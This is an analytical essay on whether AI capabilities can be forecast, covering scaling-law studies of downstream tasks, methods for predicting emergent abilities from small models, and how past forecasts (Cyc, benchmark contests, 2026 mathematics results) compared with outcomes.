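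The researchers should also test each pretrained model thousands of times on every problem before reinforcement learning begins. This would reveal abilities that an ordinary test misses, since a model that solves a problem once in every 1,000 attempts on average has a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts. Problems that a model never solved before reinforcement learning but solved reliably afterwards would be the best evidence that the training had added something new, though the earlier attempts could still have been too few to produce a very rare success.

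Pachocki's view also implies that GPT-4.5 should score above o3's 149 points if OpenAI gives it the same reinforcement learning. OpenAI could test this with models it has already built. If GPT-4.5 did not score higher, its lower loss would be hard to interpret as greater potential.

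## Can small systems show what large ones will do?

OpenAI could test Pachocki's claim about GPT-4.5 because that model already exists, but a developer deciding whether to pay for a larger model has only smaller ones to study. Curves fitted to small models can forecast a large model's loss very well. The developer also wants to know what the model will be able to do, and that requires forecasting its scores on particular tasks.

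### Most tasks don't follow a simple curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined an earlier study of 46 downstream tasks. They looked for tasks on which scores improved smoothly as loss fell, following a formula such as:

score = a·e^(c × loss) + b

Here a, b and c are constants fitted to the results. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 percent, improved in this regular way. On the other 28, scores stayed flat and then rose, got worse, changed direction, or were too noisy to show a clear trend.

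Lourie and colleagues based the 39 percent on finished results, so it doesn't measure how often forecasts succeed. A task can fit a curve afterwards even if the small models alone would not have revealed the curve. Some of the irregularity may come from how researchers ran the tests. Of the ten tasks that also appeared in a second study, three behaved differently there. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in one study and improved smoothly in the other, which gave the models more options to choose from. The second study found no trend on a set of yes-or-no questions, but its models covered only a narrow range of loss.

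Averaging over dozens of tasks gives a clearer trend, as one would expect from Ganguli's comparison with the weather. But a new kind of reasoning may affect only a few tasks, and an average would mostly hide it.

### Flat, falling and U-shaped scores

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) collects test scores for 77 language models. The Falcon models' scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, are a good example of a flat start. Guessing gets 25 percent, and the models with 1, 7, 40 and 180 billion parameters scored 25, 28, 57 and 70 percent. Someone who had seen only the first two scores would have had little reason to expect the third.

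Other scores get worse as models grow. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a contest that offered up to $100,000 for tasks that showed this. One winning entry asked models to end a well-known saying with the wrong word, such as "heavy" after "absence makes the heart grow". Larger models have seen the saying more often and are more likely to write "fonder".

Even the direction of a trend can depend on which models one studies. In Ruan's data, scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, fall from 48 to 33 percent as Pythia models grow from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. But they rise from 38 to 60 percent as the later Qwen1.5 models grow from half a billion to 72 billion parameters. The difference probably comes from the amount or kind of training text.

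Scores that fall as models grow can also rise again at larger sizes. The contest identified eleven tasks on which models with up to 280 billion parameters got worse with size. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and Tay, 2022) then tested models with up to 540 billion parameters and five times as much training compute. Scores kept falling on only four of the tasks, while on six they fell and then rose, and on one they just rose. The test on which GPT-4 reversed an earlier decline, judging whether a bet was wise, shows the same U shape. A plausible explanation is that medium-sized models learn an easy but wrong rule, such as judging a bet by whether it paid off, and only larger ones learn to weigh the odds.

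*Emergent inabilities?* (2023) points out that a single model could also pass a test early in training and fail it later, even as most of its other scores improved.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reports that scores on easy and hard questions can move in opposite directions as models grow, so the overall score looks flat. If the score on 50 easy questions rises from 25 to 35 percent while the score on 50 hard ones falls from 25 to 15, the overall score stays at 25. A forecaster who looked at the two groups separately would see that the models were changing.

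### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to extrapolate

A multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one, so it can fall even while the right answer becomes more probable. Suppose three models of increasing size have to name the capital of Australia, and the options are Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne. Each model also gives some probability to words that aren't among the options.

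| Model | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Canberra's share of the three | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 56% | right |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 40% | wrong |
| Large | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 50% | right |

The probability of the right answer, Canberra, rises steadily, but the medium model gets the question wrong. It has learned that the answer is an Australian city, which also makes Sydney more probable.

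*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* measured how much the wrong options matter, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. For each question, the researchers calculated how closely the score followed training compute across the models in a family. On a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability followed compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90 percent of questions. That fell to 40 percent when they scored the right answer's probability as a share of the total for all the options, and fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong. The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to smooth out jumps, did not restore predictability.

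Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem either. Moving probability from Melbourne to Sydney can change a right answer into a wrong one, and an opposite change on another question won't necessarily offset it. A better forecast would need a separate trend for every wrong option on every question. This may be possible, since the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together. But for a given probability of the right option, the probabilities of wrong options can differ by many orders of magnitude.

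### Predicting the score through the loss

Many forecasters now predict a task score in two steps, a method that Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, describe before proposing their own. The forecaster fits one curve that gives a model's loss on the test questions from its training compute, C, and another that gives the score from that loss:

loss = A/Cᵏ + floor

score = lowest score + rise / (1 + e^(b × (loss − midpoint)))

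The second curve is S-shaped. It starts near the score for guessing, climbs as the loss falls past the midpoint, and then levels off.

In 2024 Akshita Bhagia and colleagues used this method to predict the scores of models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Their small models took about 1 percent as much compute as the two large ones. The predictions were within 2 percentage points on four multiple-choice tests, but on four others they were off by an average of 6.9 points.

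The method works much less well if all the small models still score at chance. The table compares two S-curves for a test with four options. Both have the same steepness (b = 10), but their midpoints are at losses of 1.0 and 0.8.

| Loss | Score with midpoint 1.0 | Score with midpoint 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (small model) | 25.2% | 25.0% |
| 1.5 (small model) | 25.5% | 25.1% |
| 1.4 (small model) | 26.3% | 25.2% |
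| 0.9 (large model) | 79.8% | 45.2% |

On a test of 1,000 questions, luck typically moves a guesser's score by more than a point. The small models' scores therefore can't show which curve is right, even though the curves' predictions for the large model differ by 35 points.

### Bringing the threshold within view

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get more information from models that are still at chance. If researchers fine-tune a small model on examples of a task, its score leaves chance at a higher loss than it otherwise would. The more examples they use, the earlier this happens. The method uses that pattern:

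1. Take copies of a small model saved at different points in its training.
2. Fine-tune each copy on the task, using several different numbers of examples.
3. Fit a formula for the loss at which scores leave chance: threshold = k·(log D)ᵃ + c, where D is the number of examples and k, a and c are constants.
4. Extend the formula down to the few examples that an ordinary prompt contains. This gives the threshold for a model without fine-tuning.

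Snell and colleagues applied this method to saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked the results against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss, and often much closer.

They then left out the later copies to see how early the method would have worked. On MMLU, it could predict the threshold from models with 4.3 times less compute than the first successful model. The figure was 3.9 times for GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, 2.3 times for judging whether sentences are grammatical, and only 1.9 times for CommonsenseQA.

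This is progress on a very hard problem, but the forecasts don't reach far ahead and the standard for success was generous. By Hoffmann's corrected formula, models with 3 billion and 13 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens differ in loss by about 0.1. A forecast could therefore count as a success and still be wrong by a factor of about four in compute, which is as far ahead as any of the forecasts reached. Snell and colleagues also already knew where the thresholds were, and chose their formula partly because it gave better predictions than an alternative on the same four tests.

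Snell and colleagues made one forecast without knowing the answer. It concerned APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, of which Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved at most 0.16 percent. They predicted that a LLaMA 2 model would start to solve these problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion, so none is large enough to test the forecast.

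The method also requires examples of the task, often several hundred. A forecaster can use it to estimate when a known kind of problem will become solvable, but not to discover which new kinds of problem to test.

### Predicting one test from others

Ruan and colleagues used models that others had trained. Because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, a standard statistical technique could reduce each model's scores to three numbers, which accounted for about 97 percent of the variation among the 77 models. One number, roughly an average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80 percent. The other two mainly reflected reasoning and programming.

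They then used an S-curve to predict a model's score on a new task from these three numbers, fitting it to 47 weaker models and testing it on 30 stronger ones. The tasks included some on which researchers had reported jumps, such as unscrambling words and subtracting three-digit numbers. The predictions were much more accurate than those based on training compute, largely because different developers get very different results from the same compute. The method also accurately predicted GPT-4's overall score on a set of tasks in which models act as agents, using data from models that scored at least 10 percent lower.

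Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 models released after publication. The forecasts were largely accurate on tasks where jumps in performance had been reported, but somewhat off on mathematics problems that models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

However, the method requires the new model's scores on the standard tests, so it is mostly a way to predict one score from others once a model exists. Within a family of models, the three numbers rise fairly steadily with the logarithm of compute, so a developer could extrapolate them to a model that nobody has trained yet. Any error in the extrapolation would carry over to the forecast. The method also needs some models that score at least slightly above chance on the new task.

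### Borrowing from school exams

Truong and colleagues apply item response theory, which designers of school exams use. It uses the same formula as Ho and colleagues' capability index, but gives a difficulty and a slope to each question instead of each benchmark.

With a slope of 1, a model of ability 0 has a 50 percent chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 5 percent chance on one of difficulty 3. If every tenfold increase in compute adds 1 to ability, a model with 1,000 times the compute should get the harder question right half the time. Easy questions can therefore show how quickly models are improving while the models still fail nearly all the hard ones.

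Truong and colleagues tested this on 6,612 saved copies of models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 different mixtures of text. They used five of the mixtures to work out the difficulty of 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. For models trained on the other 20, they estimated ability from only 50 questions per benchmark, chosen to suit the model's level. Estimated ability rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, so they extended the line from small models to predict which mixtures would do best at a billion parameters.

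A forecast's error was how often it put two mixtures in the wrong order. On three benchmarks, the method did as well as the best two-step forecast, and on four it did better than every alternative. On the remaining three, it found no useful trend. Nearly all the questions in those three were about equally difficult, so they did little to separate better models from worse ones.

Getting the order right is useful for choosing training text, but the order can be right even when the scores are inaccurate. The method also works only for questions that other models have already answered, because it uses those answers to estimate how difficult each question is.

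The method also assumes that easy and hard questions measure the same ability, which a qualitative change would call into question. Karmim's networks could answer most single-fact questions but almost none that combined two facts. Anyone who treated the two kinds of question as easier and harder tests of one ability would have expected networks that did well on the first to do well on the second. Ruan's method has a similar weakness, because a new kind of reasoning might not follow the pattern that linked earlier scores.

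### How small can the models be?

All these methods would need much less computing power if very small models were enough. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that the loss follows a scaling law even in models with 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on one graphics chip. Earlier researchers had often missed this because small models are very sensitive to their training settings, such as the size of each adjustment to the parameters.

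Researchers fitted curves to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the curves on models with up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 16 settings, they still could not estimate one reliably. With 64, the law was clear but gave poor predictions, and its predictions became accurate only with 256.

At 4 million parameters, only 7.9 percent of settings came close to the best possible result. Someone who tries 4 settings at random has a 72 percent chance of finding none that good (0.921⁴ = 0.72). That chance falls to 27 percent with 16 settings and about half a percent with 64. At 134 million parameters, 28 percent of settings came close, so a short search is much more likely to succeed. A curve through badly tuned small models and well-tuned large ones would overstate the benefit of size.

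Trying so many settings still takes little compute at this size, because compute grows with the square of the number of parameters when the amount of text grows in proportion. One run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as about 65,000 runs with 4 million.

Predictions worked for models about ten times larger, but small errors grew quickly beyond that. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the curve to separate samples of 128 runs at each size, the fits agreed near the data but gave widely different values for the curve's floor. The choice of floor also changed which of two network designs looked better, one that rescales its numbers before each stage of processing or one that rescales them after. Rescaling afterwards seemed likely to do better eventually if each design had its own floor, but rescaling beforehand stayed ahead if both had the same floor.

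An error in the loss then causes an error in the predicted score. On the S-curves in the earlier example, an error of 0.05 in the loss near the midpoint changes the predicted score by about 9 points. Lourie and colleagues therefore recommend very small models for comparing network designs on the same training text, where a lower loss should mean a more capable model. They think such models are much less informative about the effect of changing the text.

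### What a fair test would require

A fair test of whether small models can be used to predict a qualitative change would use a task on which all the small models score at chance, and the forecaster would register a prediction before training of the large model begins. Nobody seems to have done both and then checked the result. OpenAI registered its coding forecast for GPT-4 in advance, but only for problems that its small models sometimes solved. Ruan's registered forecasts relied on the new models' scores on other tests. Snell and colleagues started from models at chance, but they already knew how larger models had scored on four of their tests and could not check their prediction for the fifth.

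A developer could run such a test as part of its normal work. Before training a model with ten times the compute of the last one, it would choose perhaps 20 tasks on which no existing model beats chance. For each task, forecasters would estimate the probability that the new model will clearly beat chance and predict its score if it does. A probability is better than a yes or no because training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce different results.

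The tasks would have to include some that the forecasters expect to stay at chance, since a method that predicts a breakthrough on every task will never miss one. Counting correct predictions would be a poor way to score the forecasts. If the new model beats chance on 4 of the 20 tasks, someone who always predicts no change will be right 80 percent of the time while missing every change. The Brier score, which is the average squared error of the forecasts, handles this problem fairly well. Giving every task a probability of 0.2 would score 0.16, while giving 0.7 to the four tasks that changed and 0.1 to the others would score 0.026. If a method based on small models beat the constant guess by a wide margin over several generations of models, that would be good evidence that small models contain signs of abilities they don't yet have.

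## How well have people named the next change in advance?

Nobody has yet run such a test over several generations of models. But since the 1950s people have been forecasting what machines will learn to do, and enough of the dates they gave have passed to compare their forecasts with what happened.

### Learning by reading

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), the computer scientists Lenat and Feigenbaum made an early and unusually detailed forecast that more knowledge would bring a new kind of ability. They expected that people would first have to enter a large store of common knowledge into a program by hand. Once the program knew enough, it would learn faster by reading. After it had read what people already know, it would make its own discoveries.

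Their evidence came from expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. One of these, Dendral, worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, the limits of three-dimensional space left about 43 million possible structures. Three more kinds of chemical knowledge reduced these to 1.07 million, and rules for interpreting magnetic measurements then reduced them to one.

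This is a striking example of knowledge suddenly becoming useful, but it is weak evidence for a threshold. The rules based on magnetic measurements may have been the most informative, and they might have eliminated nearly every candidate even if the researchers had added them first.

Expert systems also failed badly outside their own subjects. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a skin-disease program diagnosing measles in an old car with reddish spots. They thought common knowledge would prevent such mistakes and let programs read. To understand "the box is in the pen", for example, a reader has to know that a box won't fit inside a writing pen and infer that the pen is an enclosure.

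They estimated that a program would need fewer than a million frames, entries that each describe one concept. They got one estimate, 900,000, by multiplying 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each. They got another, 800,000, by assuming that people form four lasting memories an hour for the 200,000 hours before adulthood. They expected that entering the frames would take about 200 person-years of work over a decade and cost about $50 million. The program would then learn from language for roughly another decade, so they expected a system with human breadth and depth by about 2007.

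In *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991), the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith replied that Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum had gone straight from a broad intuition, that intelligence requires a lot of knowledge, to a detailed engineering plan. He thought they had skipped the questions in between, such as how the meaning of an entry in a knowledge base depends on the situation in which someone uses it. For example, "The shop is closed today" is useful only to someone who knows which shop and which day. If Smith was right, adding more entries of the same kind might never produce understanding.

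Lenat had started building the knowledge base, called Cyc, in 1984. Liu's *Cyc* reports that after 40 years, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, it had 30 million rules and showed no evidence of general intelligence. The project had taken ten times the labour and four times the money in the forecast. *Obituary for Cyc* (mjtsai, 2025) quotes a passage from Liu's essay saying that Lenat repeatedly predicted a breakthrough that never came.

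Cyc did have practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type a request in ordinary English, and the system was meant to explain its choices. But nearly 30 years after the forecast, the project still involved adding new information to the knowledge base.

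Lenat may never have thought success was likely. The profile *Doug Lenat* quotes him as saying that anyone with a "2-10% chance" of dramatically changing how the world works should take it. If he meant Cyc, he expected it to fail, and one failure is little evidence of whether his odds were right. The 1987 paper sounds much more confident in its dates, although it claims only "moderate" support for the programme as a whole.

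The paper also dismisses the hope that intelligence would follow "if only our neural net were big enough". Lenat and Feigenbaum were right that a machine could learn a great deal by reading, but wrong that it would first need hand-entered facts, since language models later gained broad abilities from text without them. Smith's objection explains Cyc's failure quite well, but it gave little reason to expect training on text to work so much better.

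### Contests with numerical answers

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, organised a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students, on which the best model then scored 6.9 percent. These were the median forecasts for June 2022:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
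| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Classifying images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters expected the MATH score to nearly double, but it rose sevenfold. They had not expected it to pass 50 percent until about 2025. But they slightly overestimated progress on the altered images.

The MATH result came from Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on mathematical text. Minerva wrote out its reasoning and chose the most common answer from many attempts. Google announced it days before the deadline, so the forecasts would have been much closer if the contest had ended a month earlier. But the forecasters made their predictions before researchers had shown how much written reasoning helps large models, and that surprise is harder to dismiss as bad luck.

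The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger tournament in 2022 and reviewed its short-term questions in 2025. The participants included subject experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events such as elections. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened by mid-2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
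| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An outcome with a probability of 2.3 percent should happen about once in 43 cases. Missing four times in the same direction is more worrying, but the four mistakes aren't independent, because someone who underestimated the general pace of progress would have made all of them.

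Forecasters have also been far too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 39 years after the prediction.

### Mathematics in 2026

The mathematician Timothy Gowers made a much better long-range forecast in 2000 (recounted in The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*). He predicted a golden age in which computers would do the routine work and leave mathematicians free for deeper ideas. He thought it was "unlikely to last for long" because within a century computers would prove theorems well enough to transform research. In April 2026 a team at Carnegie Mellon University wrote that the golden age was beginning.

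In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten major mathematics problems. Finding them would have cost about $2,000 in computing at the company's public prices, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. That same month, Schneier (2026) still judged AI models to be "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians" in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*.

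In October, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved at least 372 of 4,000 open problems (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, 2026). Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* adds that the results affected 90 problems on a list of the top 500, and that most came from a single prompt.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. Before 2026, then, mathematicians had resolved fewer than one of these problems a year. A forecaster who relied on that rate would have expected at most one or two in six months, and most likely none.

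Benchmark scores rose just as fast. When FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished problems, appeared in November 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems to remain too hard for AI for at least several years. Its creators later added a harder tier, and the best score on it rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent by September 2026.

The clearest test of foresight is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with the company's Claude models. Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, collects earlier forecasts, including those on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions:

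| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Expected date of a proof |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Matt Schwartz, in a bet against the mathematician Daniel Litt | by the end of 2026 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus | 2040s |
| mid-October 2026 | Terence Tao | "maybe 2050" |
| November 2026, shortly before the proof | Metaculus | about 2035 |

Schwartz won $200 at even odds. Mowshowitz points out that Litt could easily have found better terms, so the bet is poor evidence of how likely either of them thought the result was. The Metaculus forecasts are also somewhat out of date, because many users rarely revise them. Tao said that a proof would need something beyond current AI, but he may not have known what Anthropic's unreleased models could do. Even with these allowances, nearly everyone was wrong by many years.

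Claude did no better when someone asked it about the chance that a similar effort would produce a proof within 40 days. It answered 0.05 percent and called any estimate above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated. It later recognised that it should have taken the question as a hint that a proof might already exist.

Two months before the proof, the mathematician Auffinger (2026) wrote in *Open problems, open mathematics* that nobody could predict where mathematics would be in two years "or even three months". Auffinger was right that nobody could predict the details, but after August it would have been reasonable to bet that more famous problems would soon be solved, without saying which.

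### When a straight line stopped working

Extending a line through past results is a simpler way to forecast than collecting people's judgements in contests and bets. A forecast made this way in April 2024 would have been too low for Epoch AI's capability index, because the best score then began to rise about 90 percent faster.

The best score rose from about 127 in April 2024 to 154 in November 2025. At the earlier pace, it would have reached about 141. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, a 13-point difference corresponds to tasks about six times as long.

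Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve by fitting each to the early data and predicting later results, then repeating this with one more result added each time. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models did better than a single line on three measures: the capability index, the length of tasks that models can complete, and a mathematics index. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

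A single line predicted best on the fourth measure, which came from WeirdML, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on this kind of task, but the WeirdML data included only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

The two lines describe what happened well, but nobody could have drawn the line for reasoning models before there were any. Even with the later data, several accelerating curves predicted about equally well, so Epoch AI could not determine how fast future progress would be. Some of the acceleration may also come from the benchmarks, which people design to distinguish between the models available at the time.

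### Which questions forecasters got right

Of the five questions a forecast can answer, people have done best on whether a change will come. Gowers foresaw that computers would transform mathematical research, and Yudkowsky wrote in December 2024 that people should expect to hear at some point that AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis. These forecasts help with planning, but they are hard to prove wrong because they give no date.

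Predicted dates have been both too early and too late. Simon and Newell were decades too early about chess, and Lenat and Feigenbaum were also too early about learning by reading. Metaculus users were years too late about the Riemann hypothesis. So forecasters can't correct for past mistakes just by moving every date forward or back.

People have done no better at predicting the scale at which abilities appear. After Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures, Yudkowsky commented (as quoted by Mowshowitz) that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This is probably true, but outsiders hadn't seen the figures and could hardly have tried. A failed attempt by OpenAI's own researchers, who had the figures, would be stronger evidence.

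The broad area was easier to predict. Reinforcement learning is easiest to use where software can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, and Epoch AI found the acceleration mainly in those two subjects. But within mathematics, experts did not foresee which problems would be solved. One summary that Mowshowitz quotes calls a faster way to multiply whole numbers probably the most shocking of the October results, because very few people would have predicted any improvement.

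Another October result was a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, and mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a region that becomes ever thinner. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich had thought that AI might widen this region a little, which would have been a huge breakthrough. Instead, AI ruled out zeros in a strip of constant width.

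In Epoch AI's *Daniel Litt AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Litt expected AI to remain very good at some parts of mathematics and poor at others. This forecast still looks reasonable, since OpenAI's agents solved only 9 percent of the problems they attempted.

Forecasters have often been badly wrong about the size of a change, as they were on the MATH benchmark. One exception is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding scores, which covered problems that smaller models could already sometimes solve.

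Predictions of what the next change will be have been the rarest kind and the least successful. Alpöge had a general plan for the Riemann proof, which was to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting. But Claude suggested a crucial step that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians, involving a very long chain of constructions called theta lifts. Lenat and Feigenbaum had accepted this limit in advance when they wrote that people and machines working together would eventually produce wonders that unaided humans "literally cannot today imagine".

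### Too little effort, or a real limit?

Poor forecasts don't prove that good ones were impossible. People may not have tried hard enough, or may have lacked information that others had.

The tournament gives some support to this reply. On all four questions, experts gave what happened a higher probability than superforecasters did, which suggests that knowing the subject helped. Public forecasters also could not see the unreleased models that produced the largest results of 2026. A week before the Riemann proof, someone inside Anthropic could have forecast it much better than anyone on Metaculus.

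A betting market on P versus NP, another famous problem, suggests that some forecasts involved very little thought. The problem is, roughly, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In the week of the Riemann proof, the market's probability that someone would settle it before 2028 rose from 5 percent to over 50. If 5 percent had been a consistent estimate, the price should have had at most a 10 percent chance of ever reaching 50, because 0.10 × 0.50 is 0.05. Such a jump can happen, but Mowshowitz thinks the old price was too low and the new one an overreaction.

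More effort would probably not have prevented all the large misses. Forecasters on MATH had little evidence of how much written reasoning would help, and nobody fitting a trend line to scores in April 2024 had results from reasoning models. In both cases, a new method changed the relationship between past and future scores. This is close to Popper's point, since forecasting AI progress depends partly on what researchers will discover about training.

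But a forecaster can allow for a new method without being able to describe it. If new methods have changed the trend several times before, a careful forecaster can give a wider range of scores. The forecasters on MATH could have done this without knowing how Minerva would work. A wider range is more likely to include the result, but a range from 10 to 60 percent is much less useful for planning than an accurate forecast of 50.

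### Choosing cases afterwards

The most memorable forecasts are a poor sample for judging how well people predict. On 20 July 2026 a writer called Myk posted a story in which the Riemann hypothesis is settled on 21 November 2026, within a day of the real announcement. In the same story, a model claims in January 2027 to have proved that P equals NP, and in February people find a flaw in one of the best-established theorems in logic. One close match does not make Myk a reliable source of dates.

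Lucky hits like this are common if enough people guess. Suppose 1,000 people each guess the date of the same event by picking a random day in the next ten years. The chance that at least one of them comes within a day of the right date is about 56 percent (1 − (1 − 3/3,650)¹⁰⁰⁰). That guess will look astonishing to anyone who doesn't see the others.

Lists of failed predictions have the same problem. Mowshowitz took Tao's remark from a list of predictions that AI would hit a wall or miss some milestone, and such a list will contain mistakes. The Steinhardt contest and the 2022 tournament are better evidence because the organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers. djbinder's count is less exposed to selection than a list of striking breakthroughs, because djbinder ranked problems by how often papers mentioned them.

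OpenAI's 372 solutions show that its model can do remarkable mathematics, but the company has not released data on the roughly 3,600 problems its agents failed to solve. With that data, researchers could check whether anything known beforehand, such as a problem's field or the number of papers about it, distinguishes the solved problems from the unsolved ones. They could then use any pattern they found to predict which problems the next model will solve.
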